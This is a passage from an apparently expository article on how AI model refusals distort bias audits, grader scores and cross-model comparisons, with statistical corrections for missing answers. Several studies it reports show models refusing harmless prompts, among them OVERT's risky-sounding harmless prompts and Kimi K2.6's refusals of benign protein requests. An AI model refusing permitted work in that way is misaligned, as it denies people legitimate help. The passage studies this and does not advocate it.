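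For Bias-Lexicon and the two graders in the table, adding the refusals made the models look less biased against the group that Llama refused more often. Mistral's ratios imply that it flagged 34 of 137 answers about North Koreans (24.8 per cent) and 8 of 160 about Americans (5.0 per cent). The refusals add 43 responses about North Koreans, none of which it flagged, and 20 about Americans, one of which it flagged, so the rates become 34 of 180 (18.9 per cent) and 9 of 180 (5.0 per cent). The rate for North Koreans falls because each polite refusal counts as an unbiased response, and more than twice as many refusals were about North Koreans as about Americans.

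The HurtLex ratios moved in the opposite direction by accident. The program that splits text into words turned "I can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the HurtLex list. All 154 refusals therefore matched, and they scored high because the score takes length into account and many refusals are short. When Kashif and colleagues removed that entry, the ratios with refusals included fell to 0.77 and 0.97.

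A better word list or grader probably wouldn't help detect a refusal disparity, because each scores one response at a time, while the disparity is a difference between two sets of responses. Llama, used as a grader, flagged 17 refusals and in 10 of them identified the refusal itself as the harm, calling it unequal service. It applied the same reasoning to refusals of American prompts, and it could not determine from single responses which group was refused more often.

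Kashif and colleagues propose that audits report both the refusal rate for each group, calculated before any filtering, and the bias score for the answers the model did give. They also recommend a separate category for answers that open with a disclaimer about being an AI. In the first data set, 28 scored answers about Americans and 8 about North Koreans opened this way. Counting those as refusals would bring the totals to 48 for Americans and 51 for North Koreans, and the disparity would almost vanish.

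Some audits of image models report refusals by group. *VISTA* (2026) gives refusal rates for six models asked about people from five demographic groups. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7 per cent of questions about Asian people and 49.1 per cent of those about Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8 per cent of questions about Asian people and 35.4 per cent of those about Black people. The other four models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2 per cent for any group. An audit that left out Phi-3.5-Vision's refusals would cover about half of the questions about Middle Eastern people and about a third of those about Asian people.

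Refusals can also depend on the identity an evaluator assigns to the model. In *Refusal as Silence* (2024), GPT-4V refused 39.68 per cent of requests in an image task when the prompt gave it a Black transgender persona, and 30.48 per cent with a White non-binary persona. It refused less often with male and female personas. Like *VISTA*, this audit treats refusal as a result in itself.

### Mistakes in detecting refusals

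A separate refusal rate is useful only if the evaluator can find the refusals. The first version of the search by Kashif and colleagues recognised the straight apostrophe but not the curly one. In 20 replies to North Korean prompts, Llama wrote "I can’t assist with that request" with a curly apostrophe, and the search counted these replies as answers. This lowered the North Korean count in the second data set from 58 refusals to 38, while the American count stayed at 33. The ratio of North Korean to American refusals fell from 1.76 to 1.15, which hid most of the disparity.

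*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, reports the same problem. Curly apostrophes affected 134 replies from OpenAI's o3 and none from GPT-4o. Without a correction, a search for refusal phrases could have missed refusals by o3 but not by GPT-4o, making a comparison of their refusal rates unfair. The study also describes non-answers that contain no refusal phrase. When asked whether to push someone off a footbridge to save others, o1-mini sometimes treated the question as a real crisis and recommended mental health services.

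Phrase lists can miss a large share of refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared three detection methods with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Method | Refusals found, of 94 | Other replies wrongly flagged, of 106 | Refusal rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 31 phrases | 53 | 4 | 28.5% |
| Model trained to detect refusals | 87 | 13 | 50.0% |

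The true refusal rate in this sample was 47 per cent. The third method, grading with GPT-4o, labelled 94 per cent of the responses correctly. Phrase lists do better on some material. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0 per cent of responses, compared with 96.3 per cent for a trained classifier. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a phrase list tested on one set of models will work on another.

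When refusing is the desired behaviour, missed refusals make a model look less safe than it is. Menezes and colleagues reported that their Brazilian model refused 97.2 per cent of 218 harmful requests, based on an automatic search that detected no refusal in six of the replies. They read those six and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure. The corrected refusal rate is 216 of 218, or 99.1 per cent.

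Searches for refusal phrases can also wrongly flag answers as refusals. Kashif and colleagues found four such mistakes among 67 matches in their first data set. All four were long answers about North Koreans with a refusal phrase partway through. Leaving them in would have raised the ratio from 2.15 to 2.25.

Partial refusals are the hardest to classify. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used an automatic system to sort replies into compliance, partial refusal and refusal. Against two human annotators' labels, the system's F1 score was about 98 per cent for refusals but 53 to 55 per cent for partial refusals. An F1 score is high only if a system finds most replies of a type and seldom mislabels others as that type. Partial refusals can also be common. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found that nine of 18 leading models hedged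 but still helped with biology requests in the most sensitive of three risk levels. Three AI graders voted on each label, and when all three disagreed, the study used the most restrictive one. That rule makes ambiguous replies more likely to count as refusals, so a different tie-breaking rule could give a lower refusal rate for the same replies.

### When the grader refuses

Evaluators often use a language model to grade another model's replies. The grader has to read the same sensitive material as the model under test, and may decline to score the replies.

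*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 AI graders give the same verdict when the instructions are reworded. In one task, the grader chose which of two passages was more relevant to a query about COVID-19. Given identical prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the calls, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Anthropic's service marked the declined calls with its "refusal" label, so they were filter blocks. The medical subject probably triggered them, although the task was only to compare published texts.

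Sonnet 4.5's 1,000 calls produced 583 usable verdicts, 249 blocks and 168 replies that the pipeline could not read. A pipeline that counted blocks as unreadable replies would report a format failure rate of 41.7 per cent, but the rate among the 751 unblocked calls was 22.4 per cent. To separate the two, a pipeline has to identify each company's label for a block. Google's labels include "SAFETY", for example, and a pipeline that identified only Anthropic's label would report no blocks for other companies' models.

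No simple rule for scoring blocks works well. If a grader gives a verdict under one wording and is blocked under the other, counting the pair as a disagreement treats the block as a conflicting verdict. Counting a block as its own kind of verdict is worse, because a grader blocked on every item would score as perfectly consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues left out pairs with a block and repeated the comparison on the 187 of 250 items that all the graders had answered under both wordings. The estimates for the three Claude models moved by less than 0.01. However, the wording can determine whether a block occurs, so the answered pairs may not represent the rest. The researchers also reported worst-case bounds.

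The Brazilian project lost scores in the same way. Menezes and colleagues had Claude grade six models' replies to a set of Portuguese questions on a scale from 1 to 10. For two of the six safety questions, Claude returned no score for any model, regardless of the reply. The published averages therefore covered only four questions, but nothing in the results indicated this. A search of the project's records found the same gap in all eight earlier sets of results from this test. The researchers now print the number of scored replies beside each average and count the grader's refusals separately.

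These missing scores contain no information about the models under test. All six models had answered the two questions, some perhaps well and others badly, and the scores were lost afterwards, during grading. Scoring the ungraded replies as failures would penalise the Brazilian model for a decision by Anthropic's filter. Leaving them out treats the six models equally but narrows the test and may remove its most sensitive questions. On the four remaining questions, the Brazilian model averaged 9.00 and its strongest rival 9.75, a lead that two more scores could easily have reversed.

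The distortion is more serious when a grader declines because of the reply rather than the question. Suppose a model gives 10 harmful replies and 90 safe ones, and the grader declines to score 8 of the harmful ones. The evaluator then sees 2 harmful replies among 92, a rate of 2.2 per cent instead of 10. The model looks safer than it is because the scores are missing not at random: harmful replies are more likely to go unscored.

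Zhang and colleagues compared requests with and without a blank image. When their grader gave no verdict on one version of a request, they removed both versions from the comparison, and they reported how many they had lost. Both conditions therefore cover the same requests, but the result does not apply to the ones they removed.

### Graders that decline sexual images

AI graders also refuse to score some images. *RISE* (2026), a study of the safeguards on image generators, compared 14 models as graders of 582 generated images. People had labelled 216 of these images as sexually explicit. The table shows five of the graders.

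| Grader | Images refused | Images lost to errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 242 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 261 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 |

The table lists Claude's missing scores as errors, but the text describes Claude as having "refused or errored", so the cause is unclear. GPT-4.1 also seems to have refused every sex scene in the Turku film study. Two other OpenAI models graded nearly all the images, so an evaluator can't predict a grader's refusals from its developer alone.

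GPT-4.1's 242 refusals could make its results almost meaningless, even if it scored every other image correctly. The true share of explicit images was 216 of 582, or 37 per cent. If GPT-4.1 had refused all the explicit images, their share of the remaining images would be zero. If it had refused only images that were not explicit, the share would be 216 of 340, or 64 per cent. *RISE* does not break the refusals down by label, so we cannot tell whether they raised or lowered the share. The researchers excluded GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose scores they had compared with the human labels.

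Another approach is to turn the refusal into a score. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) tests a way to stop image generators from producing nudity and violence. As an additional check, the researchers asked GPT-4o for the probability that each image showed nudity. It declined to score some unsafe images, and they gave each of these a probability of 1. This is better than dropping the images, which would make the generator look safer. The assigned score is accurate if the grader declines only images that are unsafe.

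That condition would fail for GPT-4.1 on the *RISE* images. The rule would mark all 242 refused images as explicit, but people found only 216 explicit images in the whole set, so at least 26 labels would be wrong. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the rule would affect one image. The nudity study does not report how many images GPT-4o declined, so readers can't tell how much of its measured nudity rate comes from the rule.

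## Why models from different companies refuse the same material

Companies restrict some of the same material, such as sexual images. Comparisons across companies suggest that most commercial models refuse the most explicit or dangerous requests and differ widely on milder ones. But matching gaps in two models' results don't always mean that their companies follow a common rule. Schuhmann and colleagues attributed matching gaps in the results for GPT-4o Audio and Hume Voice to such a rule, but the gaps more likely came from file names and missing labels.

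### How alike the refusals are

In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, to describe 1,200 images. Each image showed a harmful instruction in black type, with 100 images in each of 12 hazard categories. The researchers also made a harmless version of each image by replacing the dangerous words, for example changing a question about making a bomb to one about making a cake. Only one model, Llama 4 Scout, had a failure rate above 2 per cent on the harmless images.

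The table gives results for nine of the models on the harmful images. The first column of figures includes replies that described the image but added a warning. The second leaves those out, because an evaluator could still use the description.

| Model | Company | Refused | Refused without a usable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 70.3% | 69.6% |
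| GPT-4.1 Mini | OpenAI | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Meta | 35.7% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Alibaba | 20.1% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 14.5% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 13.9% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Pixtral 12B | Mistral | 2.8% | 0.1% |

The refusal rates of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differ by 68 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout differ by 0.1. Ren and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on each developer's safety training and policies, not on the size of the model. The gap between the two OpenAI models suggests that it also varies between releases from the same developer.

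The models were more alike in which categories they refused most. Nearly every company's models refused instructions about child sexual exploitation and suicide most strongly. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and the Llama models had almost the same refusal profile across all 12 categories, with fewer refusals on privacy and intellectual property.

Even a widely shared refusal can have exceptions. In one example from the sexual content category, most models refused to describe an image containing a request for incest-related material, but GPT-5 answered directly, which Ren and colleagues count as a serious safety failure. The images in this category contain only text, so they test how a model reacts to sexual words. The same model might treat a photograph differently.

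Image generators also respond similarly to extreme requests and differently to mild ones. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested four generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which they tested both through its API and on the ChatGPT website. They used about 200 prompts per category, or 100 for the website. The harmless prompts in the table sounded risky.

| Generator | Harmless prompts, sexual content | Harmful prompts, sexual content | Harmless prompts, privacy of individuals |
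|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68.0% refused | 100.0% | 36.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0% | 99.5% | 14.5% |
| DALL-E 3, website | 36.5% | 100.0% | 88.0% |
| DALL-E 3, API | 34.0% | 98.5% | 7.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5% | 16.5% | 0.0% |

Models from Google, OpenAI and FLUX's developer differ in how often they refuse harmless prompts, but an evaluator who tried only the harmful sexual prompts would think the three companies had the same rule. The refusal rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused.

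Similar average rates can also hide disagreement about particular requests. In *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models*, Balestri (2025) sent 16 text requests to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 30 times each, and compared the results with an earlier test of ChatGPT-4o. Gemini accepted 54 per cent of the attempts on nine sexual requests and ChatGPT 37 per cent. On the seven requests about violence or drugs, Gemini accepted 72 per cent of the attempts and ChatGPT 69 per cent. Yet ChatGPT accepted one of those seven requests all 30 times, and Gemini never accepted it.

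The two models' acceptance rates for the nine sexual requests have a correlation of 0.53, but with so few requests, this could be due to chance. Balestri tested ChatGPT in June 2024 and Gemini in January 2025, so some of the differences between them could come from changes over time rather than from the companies.

In several text-only studies, Llama 3.1 8B produced nearly all the refusals. It was the only one of six models with repeated complete refusals in *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), and the only one with notable refusals in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), where a small GPT model and DeepSeek-V3 refused almost nothing. It also produced all 154 refusals in the bias audit by Kashif and colleagues. Most other models may therefore respond to material that one model refuses. The four chatbots in the urology test also differed, declining anywhere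 from none to all of the same 16 images.

### Testing for likeness beyond the topic

Two models will share some refusals by chance. Cohen's kappa, the unweighted form of the measure used for the portraits, gives the agreement beyond that:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of items that both models refuse or both answer. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each model kept its refusal rate but refused independently of the other.

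Suppose two models each refuse 100 of 1,000 items and 60 of those refusals fall on the same items.

| | Model B refuses | Model B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A refuses | 60 | 40 |
| Model A answers | 40 | 860 |

1. The models agree on 60 + 860 = 920 items, so Pₒ = 0.92.
2. By chance, both would refuse 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the items and both would answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so Pₑ = 0.82.
3. κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56.

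A kappa of 0.56 looks like strong evidence of a common rule. But suppose that all the refusals fall within 200 sensitive items, and repeat the calculation on those alone. Each model refuses half of them, and they agree on 60 + 60 = 120. Now Pₒ is 0.60, Pₑ is 0.50, and

κ = (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20.

Most of the overlap between the two models' refusals came from the subject matter. Both models refused the same 60 items, 50 more than expected by chance across the whole test. But they refused only sensitive items, and among those items alone, 50 shared refusals would be expected by chance. Subject matter therefore accounts for 40 of the 50 extra shared refusals, leaving 10 unexplained.

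Severity could account for the last 10 shared refusals. If half of the sensitive items are explicit and half mild, and each model refuses 75 of the explicit ones and 25 of the mild ones, both models would refuse about 56 of the same explicit items and 6 of the same mild ones by chance. The total of 62 is slightly more than the 60 observed. Evaluators should therefore compare the models within groups of items that match in both subject and severity. Any remaining overlap beyond chance would be harder to explain without a more specific link between the models.

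Kappa cannot be high when two models refuse at very different rates. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4 per cent of the harmful images in DUAL-Bench and GPT-5 refused 2.8 per cent, so their kappa could not exceed about 0.02 even if GPT-4.1 had refused every image that GPT-5 did. In such a case, it would be more informative to report the share of the more permissive model's refusals that the stricter model also made.

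Kappa can also be misleading when one outcome is very rare. *DeflectBench* (2026), a test of whether models will produce fallacious arguments, reports a kappa of 0.57 for one label on Claude's replies, although the two sets of labels disagreed on only 0.2 per cent of replies. Almost none of the replies had that label, so the two sets would have agreed on nearly all of them by chance. Publishing the four counts used to calculate kappa lets readers see when this has happened.

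Whether models appear to refuse the same material also depends on what the evaluator counts as a refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a test of assistants that see through a wearer's camera, found that open models such as Qwen2.5-Omni often refused outright and stopped, while closed models such as Meta's Muse Spark tended to warn about the danger and suggest something safer. Searching for refusal phrases would make these two models look different, but counting any response that withholds harmful help would make them look more alike.

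Kappa also doesn't show what caused the gaps. The gaps of GPT-4o Audio and Hume Voice have a kappa of 0.52 across the 40 emotion categories, although a safety rule probably caused few of them.

### Comparisons item by item

The most detailed recent comparison, RefusalBench, uses only text. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent 141 requests about protein design to 19 models, repeating each request five times per model. The requests come in sets of three that pose the same kind of task for different targets, from an ordinary human protein to a dangerous toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 per cent for Kimi K2.6.

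The published counts are enough to calculate kappa for successive versions of one company's model. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed on only 6 of 703 paired replies, for a kappa of about 0.98. Opus 4.7 refused in 112 cases where Opus 4.6 had answered and answered in one case where Opus 4.6 had refused, for a kappa of about 0.46. A single update can thus change refusals substantially, and most of the newly refused requests were about harmless targets.

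Weidener and colleagues also correlated the refusals of every pair of models and grouped the models whose refusals were most alike. One group contained the four Claude models, Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI, Grok 4.20 from xAI and GPT-5.4 Mini from OpenAI. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.5 was in a different group, so models from the same company did not always have the most similar refusals.

The researchers describe the first group as models that refuse more as the biological risk rises. They calculated the correlations over all three risk levels together, so, as in the kappa example, two models could look alike just because both react to risk. Correlations within a single level would be a stricter test, but they can't be calculated for the Claude models at the highest level, because those models refused everything there and left no variation to compare.

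The sharpest contrast in the study may come from how it counted missing answers. DeepSeek R1's refusals correlated negatively with those of all four Claude models (−0.23 to −0.33). Weidener and colleagues describe the two companies' models as following "irreconcilable refusal logics", because Claude mostly refused design tasks and R1 refused requests to write scripts. But by the study's main definition of refusal, R1 refused only 0.3 per cent of the time, or about two replies out of 705, which is too few to produce such a pattern. The comparison seems to include replies classed as "non-responsive", which covers off-topic and truncated text. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and may have reached its output limit when it had to write a script.

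Models from different developers can agree closely on clear-cut requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tested six models on 269 sets of four prompts. In each set, a model should decline one prompt because it asks about something fictional and another because it is sensitive, and should answer two harmless counterparts. All six models did this on 213 sets (79 per cent). The researchers designed the prompts to produce this result, so the figure is weak evidence of how closely models agree on borderline material.

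A fair comparison between models also needs to account for how consistently each one responds to the same prompt. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on the same 7,664 prompts and logged filter blocks separately from refusals. It then retested every refused prompt outside the harmful category four more times, for a total of 18,072 repeats. Some prompts got a refusal on one try and an answer on another. If a model's kappa with its own repeat run is 0.7, a kappa of 0.6 with another company's model is close to the most an evaluator could expect.

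### Possible common causes

Similar usage policies are the simplest explanation for shared refusals of sexual material. If this explanation is right, models should agree on broad subjects and extreme cases, disagree on borderline ones, and change what they refuse whenever a company revises its rules. The OVERT results fit the first two predictions well. Ren and colleagues also note that the guidelines for both ChatGPT and Gemini prohibit spreading potentially harmful text, which could lead a model to refuse even to describe such text.

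However, neither benchmark compares the companies' written policies. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Google and OpenAI have distinct policies, but they infer this from the refusals. Some companies may have broader bans than others. According to the GDELT Project, which catalogues world news media, some vendors reject all images in their most sensitive categories, including pictures of people or protests, as policy violations. It argues that companies have much less reason to stop a model from detecting harmful content than from generating it. A policy that made this distinction would let a model rate a sex scene but not generate one.

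Refusals change as companies replace their models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than the versions they replaced, while Mistral's Pixtral models barely changed. With the Turku film clips, however, GPT-4 Turbo rated all the sex scenes and the newer GPT-4.1 rated none. Rules on adult content also differ between companies and can change between two tests. To attribute a shared gap in the data to company policy, an evaluator would need the rules that applied to each product on the day of the test.

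If shared law explains the refusals, nearly all models should refuse material that is illegal almost everywhere, and refusals of other material should differ by country. The strong refusals on child sexual exploitation in DUAL-Bench are consistent with this, but companies would have good reason to refuse such material without a law. Weidener and colleagues cite earlier work in which models from China refused politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than other models did. Their own biology test found no difference between American and Asian models (p = 0.393), but this is a weak test because models within each region varied widely. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5 per cent of requests about harmless proteins, while the other five Asian models refused 6 per cent or less. Law is also unlikely to explain why a model refuses to rate a lawful film scene.

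Shared hazard lists may explain why the profiles of GPT-4.1 and the Llama models look so similar. The 12 categories in DUAL-Bench come from a list by MLCommons, an industry consortium, that Meta also uses for its safety classifier, Llama Guard. Companies that train their models on the same list should see them refuse items that fall just inside a category and answer similar ones just outside it. DUAL-Bench can't test this explanation, because Ren and colleagues built it from the same list and used Llama Guard to check and sort the instructions. It also would not show any similarity outside those categories.

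Other evaluators draw on similar lists of harms. In *VLSU*, for example, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) took 15 harm categories from established safety taxonomies. If evaluators and developers use the same categories, tests will tend to find refusals in the categories where developers trained models to refuse.

The lists do not explain some of the gaps in emotion and film studies well. The 12 categories in DUAL-Bench do not include drunkenness. Its definition of sexual content covers "responses that contain erotica". A rating of 8 out of 10 for nudity contains no erotica, so a model that refuses to give one goes further than the definition requires.

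A filter supplied by one vendor would produce much closer matches. Models behind the same filter should lose the same individual items and return the same kind of error, and the gaps should disappear when the evaluator reaches a model without going through the filter. Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, has its own content filter, and Weidener and colleagues recorded its blocks as refusals by the model. An evaluator who tested several companies' models through one such service could mistake the service's filter for agreement between the companies.

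Refusal rates for the same model can depend heavily on how users access it. The ChatGPT website and the API both offer DALL-E 3, but the website refused 88.0 per cent of harmless prompts about individuals' privacy, while the API refused 7.5 per cent. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI filters more strictly on the website because it serves the general public.

Changing the instructions can help reveal a filter, because a filter that responds mainly to a request's subject should be less sensitive to wording than a model is. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts (the standing instructions that accompany each request). The overall refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. They conclude that their Claude results measure Anthropic's whole service, including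 its filters, rather than the models alone.

Training a model on another model's outputs could also pass on refusals. The student model should then share its teacher's quirks, such as the wording of an apology or the refusal of a harmless item that other models accept. None of these refusal studies tests for that. A gap might also spread this way without any refusal. Gemini gave the EmoNet-Face portraits few ratings above zero for sexual lust, so a model trained only on its labels would learn to see little lust. That model would appear unable to recognize lust rather than reluctant to report it.

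Finally, the evaluators' own pipeline can create a gap shared across models. If it did, another team testing the same models should not find that gap. The gap may also include harmless items, as with the missing ratings for gratitude and hope in EmoNet-Voice.

A pipeline can cause real refusals as well as faults. Zhang and colleagues made models from three developers stricter by attaching a blank image to harmless requests. Refusals rose from 5.8 to 23.0 per cent in a Kimi model and from 4.5 to 15.6 per cent in Google's Gemma 3 12B, and a small Qwen model also became stricter. Filler text had a larger effect on Gemma, raising its refusals to 29.6 per cent.

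The wording of the instructions can have an even larger effect. Palaskar and colleagues changed how they framed the task and reduced Gemini 1.5's refusals of borderline material from 62.4 to 10.4 per cent, and of unsafe material from 90.8 to 53.9 per cent. An evaluator who gives every model the same cautious instructions could therefore produce the same gap in every model's results, which milder instructions would mostly remove.

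If other companies' models also refuse the sex scenes in the film study, the most plausible common cause is that the companies have similar policies. But at least one of those models, Grok 4.1, rated every clip.

### When refusals count as wrong answers

Researchers also compare models by their mistakes, and refusals can distort that comparison. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. They left out correct answers because two accurate models would agree on most questions just by being right.

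One of their data sets has the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Two models from the same company matched slightly more often, and accurate models matched considerably more often, even when they came from different companies.

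The baseline of one third assumes that all wrong options are equally plausible. Some are usually more plausible than others, so models with nothing else in common may choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others. But some matches are too close for that explanation. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Training on shared outputs or a common underlying model could produce such a match.

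Suppose a pipeline records every refusal as a wrong answer with the same code, such as "none". The two models from the kappa example receive 1,000 four-option questions. Each correctly answers 70 per cent of the questions it doesn't refuse, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Questions | Number | Both marked wrong | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models answer | 860 | 77 | 26 |
| One model refuses | 80 | 24 | 0 |
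| Both models refuse | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **161** | **86** |

On the questions that both models answered, they chose the same wrong option a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. Counting shared refusals as matching wrong answers raises the figure to 53 per cent (86 out of 161), which makes the models seem to share weaknesses that their actual answers don't show. If the pipeline marked refusals as wrong but never as matching, the figure would fall to 16 per cent.

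Shared refusals also raise measured agreement when the evaluator compares only whether each model was right or wrong. Kappa for the two models' correctness is 0 on the questions that both answered and about 0.1 over all 1,000. If the shared refusals all concern sexual images, both models will appear to be poor at interpreting such images, and an evaluator may look for the cause in their visual training.

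Coding refusals as answers can also corrupt an answer key. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each model used this way overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. If the key recorded the marking model's refusal as "none", any model that refused the same question would be marked correct.

Refusals can hide agreement between results as well as create it. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares several ways of measuring the persuasiveness of 15 models, including one that asks them to argue for false claims. The models declined to do so in between 12 per cent (EXAONE 4.0.1 32B) and 84 per cent (Claude Fable 5.1) of paragraphs, and those that declined more often scored lower (a Spearman correlation of −0.81). The resulting ranking had an average correlation of −0.26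 with the rankings from the other reliable methods. When the researchers scored only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, the correlation rose to 0.38, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91 per cent, against a median of 63. In the original ranking, reluctance to mislead people had therefore counted as a lack of persuasive skill.

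## How to report refusals and correct for them

After counting a model's refusals, evaluators must decide how to score them, and that decision can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose a test has 900 ordinary items and 100 sensitive ones. Model A gets 720 of the ordinary items right, refuses 60 of the sensitive ones and gets 24 of the other 40 right. Model B answers everything.

| | Model A | Model B |
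|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items right | 720 of 900 | 702 of 900 |
| Sensitive items right | 24 of the 40 it answered | 58 of 100 |
| Coverage | 94.0% | 100% |
| Answered-only score | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Refusal-as-wrong score | 74.4% | 76.0% |

Model A leads by about 3 points if the evaluator leaves out refusals and trails by 1.6 points if the evaluator counts them as wrong. The two rules differ only in their assumption about the 60 answers Model A refused to give.

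### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can first work out how much the missing answers could matter. Let N be the number of items, R the number the model got right, and M the number with no usable answer. Scoring the missing answers first as all wrong and then as all right gives

R / N ≤ score on the whole test ≤ (R + M) / N.

For Model A, the bounds are 744/1,000 = 74.4 per cent and 804/1,000 = 80.4 per cent. The lower bound is the refusal-as-wrong score, and the answered-only score always falls between the bounds. The bounds differ by M / N, the share of answers that are missing, which is 6 points here.

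On the sensitive items alone, the same 60 refusals put the bounds at 24 and 84 per cent. That range is too wide to show much about how well Model A handles sensitive material, although the range for the whole test looks narrow. Evaluators should therefore calculate bounds for each category with missing answers.

Bounds also apply to the difference between two models. Model A could be from 1.6 points behind Model B to 4.4 points ahead. It would tie with Model B if it got 16 of the 60 refused items right, or 27 per cent. Guessing would get about 15 right if these were multiple-choice questions with four options. An evaluator with good reason to think Model A would do clearly better than guessing can therefore rank it first on this set of items without estimating its score exactly.

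Sometimes the bounds alone are enough to settle a comparison. In the test of AI graders by Bellibatlu and colleagues, 130 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 500 pairs of verdicts on COVID-19 passages were incomplete because of filter blocks, so its consistency between the two wordings could have been anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no blocks and scored 0.930, so Sonnet would have been less consistent even if all the missing pairs had agreed. Part of the difference comes from unreadable replies, which the researchers counted as disagreements.

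The bounds cover only the uncertainty from missing answers. If the 1,000 items are a sample of the questions an evaluator cares about, sampling error adds uncertainty of about 2.6 points in either direction to a score near 78 per cent.

### Filling in by category

Both ends of the range are unlikely, so an evaluator may want an estimate in between. Statisticians call filling in a missing value imputation. The simplest version here gives the refused items the accuracy Model A achieved on the other items in their category. It got 24 of 40 sensitive items right, or 60 per cent, so the evaluator credits it with 36 of the 60 it refused:

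(720 + 24 + 36) / 1,000 = 78.0%.

This is more sensible than leaving the refusals out. Leaving them out in effect assumes that Model A would have scored its overall average of 79.1 per cent on the refused items, but it did much worse on sensitive items.

Filling in by category assumes that, within a category, the refused items are no harder for the model than the answered ones, so that answers are missing at random given the category. This assumption can fail because a model tends to refuse the most explicit items, which may also be the ones it interprets least accurately. For example, a company might remove explicit images from its training data and also train the model to refuse them. The model would then be unable to interpret the images it refuses, and its results on milder images would make it look more capable than it is.

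The estimate also depends on only 40 answers, so a measured accuracy of 60 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 45 to 74 per cent. At those rates, the model would have answered 27 to 44 of the refused items correctly. Multiple imputation, a more careful method, shows this uncertainty by filling in the gaps many times with different plausible answers and measuring how much the results vary. No version of imputation by category works if the model refused every item in the category, as GPT-4.1 seems to have done with the sex scenes in the Turku film study.

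### Weighting by the chance of answering

Another approach leaves the gaps empty and gives more weight to the answers that resemble them. If a model answers a certain kind of item with probability p, each answer of that kind counts 1/p times:

weighted score = (sum of 1/p over correct answers) / (sum of 1/p over all answers).

Model A answered all the ordinary items, so each of those answers has a weight of 1. It answered 40 per cent of the sensitive items, so each of those answers has a weight of 2.5. The score is (720 + 24 × 2.5) / (900 + 40 × 2.5) = 78.0 per cent. Filling in by category gives the same score because both methods use the same information.

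Weighting can use more than the category. Evaluators have an advantage here over pollsters, who may know little about the people who didn't respond. An evaluator still has every refused item and can ask people to rate how explicit it is. Suppose half of the sensitive items are mild and half explicit:

| Sensitive items | Number | Answered | Right | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50 | 35 | 22 | 1.43 |
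| Explicit | 50 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The 24 correct answers now stand for about 51 of the 100 sensitive items, and Model A's score falls to 77.1 per cent. This estimate accounts better for the refusals, but it is fragile, because one more correct answer on an explicit item would have raised the score on the whole test by a full point.

Like filling in by category, weighting fails if the model refuses every item of one kind. Even when the model answers some, weighting assumes that the five explicit items Model A answered are like the 45 it refused. Model A may have answered those five because it failed to detect their explicit content, in which case they would be a very poor guide to the other 45.

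### Modelling how hard each item is

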